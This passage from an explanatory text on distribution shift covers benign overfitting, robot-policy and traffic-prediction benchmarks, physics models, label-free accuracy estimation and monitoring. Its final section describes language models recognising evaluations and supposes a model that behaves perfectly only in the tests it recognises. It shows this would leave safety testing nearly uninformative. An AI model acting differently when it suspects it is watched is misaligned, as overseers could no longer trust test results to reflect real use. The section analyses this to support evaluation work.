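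where $s$ is the share of the inputs' variance that lies in directions of small variance. Widening the network shrinks only $p/m$. In one of their example distributions, $s$ approaches 1, so widening a network from $m=p$ to ten times that width would reduce the bracket from about 2 to 1.1, and no width could bring it below 1. Their upper bound has the same term in $p/m$ and a constant part that remains at any width.

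The benefit arises because the noise memorised from different examples lies in directions that hardly overlap. A random shift does not line up with these directions, and adding hidden units reduces the overlap further. Averaging several independently trained networks has a similar effect, but it helps less when the networks are already very wide.

The theorem applies only to extreme cases, since it requires $p\ge n^4$. For 100 training examples, that means at least 100 million coordinates. The simulations used 40 examples with 40 coordinates, far outside this range, and error under shift still fell as the network widened. But the label noise in those simulations had a variance of only 0.000025, so much of the improvement may have come from a better fit to the true function rather than from the mechanism in the theorem.

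Hao and colleagues cite several results that suggest larger models may be less robust. The bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues becomes looser as the class of models grows, but a loose upper bound does not show that large models do worse. A more serious objection comes from work showing that larger models can rely more easily on unstable features, such as the stain. A small model that uses only the stain gets 5% of its training cases wrong, so training still pushes it towards a better feature. A large model can use the stain for 95% of cases and memorise the rest, which leaves no training error to push it towards the tumour.

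These results can all be true because they concern different shifts. Randomly displacing the inputs leaves the stain's relation to the diagnosis intact, whereas moving to a new hospital may reverse it. An attacker can target the directions that hold the memorised noise. Hao and Zhang (2024), also studying benign overfitting, show that the error under attack grows without limit as the number of training examples increases. Knowing that a model is over-parameterised is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave in an unknown environment.

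### Robot arms under 42 kinds of change

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure what happens when researchers change conditions on purpose. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 17 policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. It has 22 changes made before the robot starts, such as a moved camera, and 20 made while it works, such as moving the target object. The researchers tested every policy on eight tasks. These are average success rates for six of the policies:

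| Policy | No change | Changed before the start | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Over all 17 policies, changes before the start lowered success by 25 to 42 points, and changes during the task lowered it by 17 to 33. Policies usually kept their ranking, though the researchers stress exceptions such as FastWAM and $\pi_{0.5}$. In the published averages, the rank correlation with ordinary success is about 0.77 for changes before the start and 0.93 for changes during the task. Ordinary success therefore predicted fairly well which policy would do better under these changes, but it was a poor guide to the success rate itself.

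The averages also hide complete failures. Under one change to how the robot executes its actions, most of the policies scored 0%, while X-VLA scored 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%. The timing of a change also affects success. LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera had moved before the task began and 60.8% when it moved during the task.

Policies that coped with single changes often failed under two at once. $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 70.0% under one change and 92.5% under another. If the failures were independent, it would have scored about 65% under both, but it scored 12.5%. That is exactly one task in eight, and all five policies in this test scored between 9.2% and 12.9%, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible for any policy.

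Extra training helped $\pi_{0.5}$ handle the kinds of change included in that training. The researchers trained it on 80 demonstrations that included five kinds of change, then tested it on other tasks with the same five kinds. Its average success rate under those changes rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With obstacles in the robot's path, the rate rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with a differently calibrated camera it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. Because the tests repeated the kinds of change used in training, the gain may not extend to a kind that nobody thought of.

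### Predicting traffic in unfamiliar scenes

In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict where vehicles and pedestrians will go. They created new environments without collecting any data. They used about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and kept one extreme of the collection for testing instead of splitting it at random. One split held out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, another the 15% with the highest safety relevance, and a third the scenes with unusual road layouts.

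When the scenes were split at random, the average error in the predicted final position was 0.6% higher on test scenes than on validation scenes. It was 21% higher when the test scenes had many irrelevant road users, 11% higher when they were safety-relevant and 13% higher when they had unusual roads. Predicted collisions rose most in the safety-relevant scenes, by 26%.

Navarro and colleagues score every model in two ways. Quality compares its errors with those of a naive model that sees only the past movement of the vehicle. Stability compares its errors with those of the same model trained and tested on the random split. For each type of error, the score is

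$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{reference error, familiar scenes}}{\text{model error, familiar scenes}}\times\frac{\text{reference error, unfamiliar scenes}}{\text{model error, unfamiliar scenes}}}$$

and higher is better. Averaging over types of error and the three shifts gives:

| Model | Weights | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.6 million | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 2.28 | 0.84 |
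| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| MTR | 27.2 million | 2.24 | 0.99 |

The stability and accuracy rankings are almost opposite. The naive model is the most stable because its accuracy was low to begin with. On unusual roads, its predicted final position was off by 7.7 metres, compared with 2.9 for Wayformer.

The split also raised the naive model's stability score without making the model more robust. Holding out the unusual roads made the remaining scenes easier for it, and its error on familiar scenes fell from 10.6 to 8.0 metres.

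Size does not explain either ranking, but the models also differ in design. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences in results to the shift, but each model was trained only once per split, so some of the differences could come from the random seed.

### Physics models and the problem with ratios

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that predict how a physical system, such as a wave or a fluid, will develop. Its 60,000 measurements cover every combination of five architectures, four versions of each (one trained from scratch and three pre-trained in different sizes), eight kinds of physics, three mixtures of training data, 25 test conditions and five measures of how far ahead the model predicts. The test conditions varied how much the system changes between frames and how complex its starting state is.

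Here, the damage from a shift is a model's error under the new condition divided by its error under familiar conditions. When the system changed faster or slower than anything in training, the median damage was 1.9, but a few very bad cases raised the mean to 4.8. When the starting state was unfamiliar, the median damage was 1.3.

When speed changed, alone or together with unfamiliar starting states, mean damage was 4.22 for the small pre-trained models and 6.28 for the large ones. Damage is the ratio of error in new conditions to error in familiar ones, so it can rise even when both errors fall. For example, if error falls from 0.10 to 0.05 in familiar conditions and from 0.40 to 0.30 in new ones, damage rises from 4 to 6. The higher figure therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models are less robust.

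In absolute terms, the large version had the lowest error in 23 of the 40 combinations of architecture and physics, but the small version did better in a quarter of the comparisons between the two. The same pattern appears with training data, where a mixture with more complex examples lowered the average error under unfamiliar speeds from 0.436 to 0.424 but raised the damage from 4.33 to 4.98.

Pre-training was no more reliable. It made predictions worse than those of a same-size model trained from scratch in 15 of the 40 combinations. The largest percentage increases in error were on Fisher–KPP, an equation for spreading populations, where errors were so small that a tripled error could still be low.

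### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital that has started to use a model has plenty of scans before it has confirmed diagnoses. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a way to use them in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). On labelled data from the old environment, find a confidence threshold $t$ such that the share of inputs below it equals the error rate. The predicted accuracy in the new environment is then

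$$\Pr\big(\text{confidence}\ge t\big)$$

If 10% of the old scans fell below the threshold and 25% of the new ones do, the method predicts that accuracy has dropped from 90% to 75%.

Agreement between models can also help estimate accuracy in a new environment. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues found that when models' accuracy under a shift is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, the rates at which pairs of networks agree follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line on unlabelled data and use it to estimate each model's accuracy under the shift.

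Both methods fail if the model remains confident while the relation between its features and the correct label changes. If the stain's relation to the diagnosis reverses, networks that rely on the stain will be as confident as before and will agree with one another, but they will be wrong. No method can avoid this problem. The unlabelled scans are the same in both of the imaginary worlds from the start of this section, so any method predicts the same accuracy for both.

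### Monitoring a model in use

Monitoring can detect some of these failures after they start. The simplest monitors compare new inputs with old ones, often by training a classifier to tell them apart. They miss a change in the relation between symptoms and disease if the symptoms remain equally common. They can also raise false alarms, since a new scanner may leave a mark on every image without affecting any diagnosis.

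Labelled cases are more reliable. With 300 confirmed diagnoses a week, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a drop to 85% would usually show within a week or two. But confirmation can take months, and some labels never arrive. If the hospital biopsies only the patients the model flags, it may not learn about the tumours the model missed. Even good monitoring shortens failures without preventing them, so it is not enough if the first failure is catastrophic.

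### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model given similar inputs behaves the same way in testing and in use. This assumption can fail if a language model detects signs of a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

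A model that can tell tests from real use acts as a classifier between two environments, and the more accurate it is, the more the environments must differ. An AUC of 0.83 is possible only if the total variation distance between the two kinds of text is at least 0.42. Even if the failure rate in those tests is known to be below one in a million, the best guarantee this gives for real use is therefore a failure rate of at most 42%. The model may fail less often than that, but establishing this from the tests requires a further assumption about how it behaves.

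A model can recognise that it is being tested without behaving differently, but recognition sometimes affects what it does. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested.

Suppose a model recognises a share $s$ of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at a rate $q$ whenever it suspects nothing. The failure rate in testing is then $(1-s)q$, so $n$ tests without a failure show at 95% confidence only that

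$$q\;\lesssim\;\frac{3}{(1-s)\,n}$$

For 3,000 tests, the limit is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, the results provide no information about $q$. The tester does not know $s$ either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.
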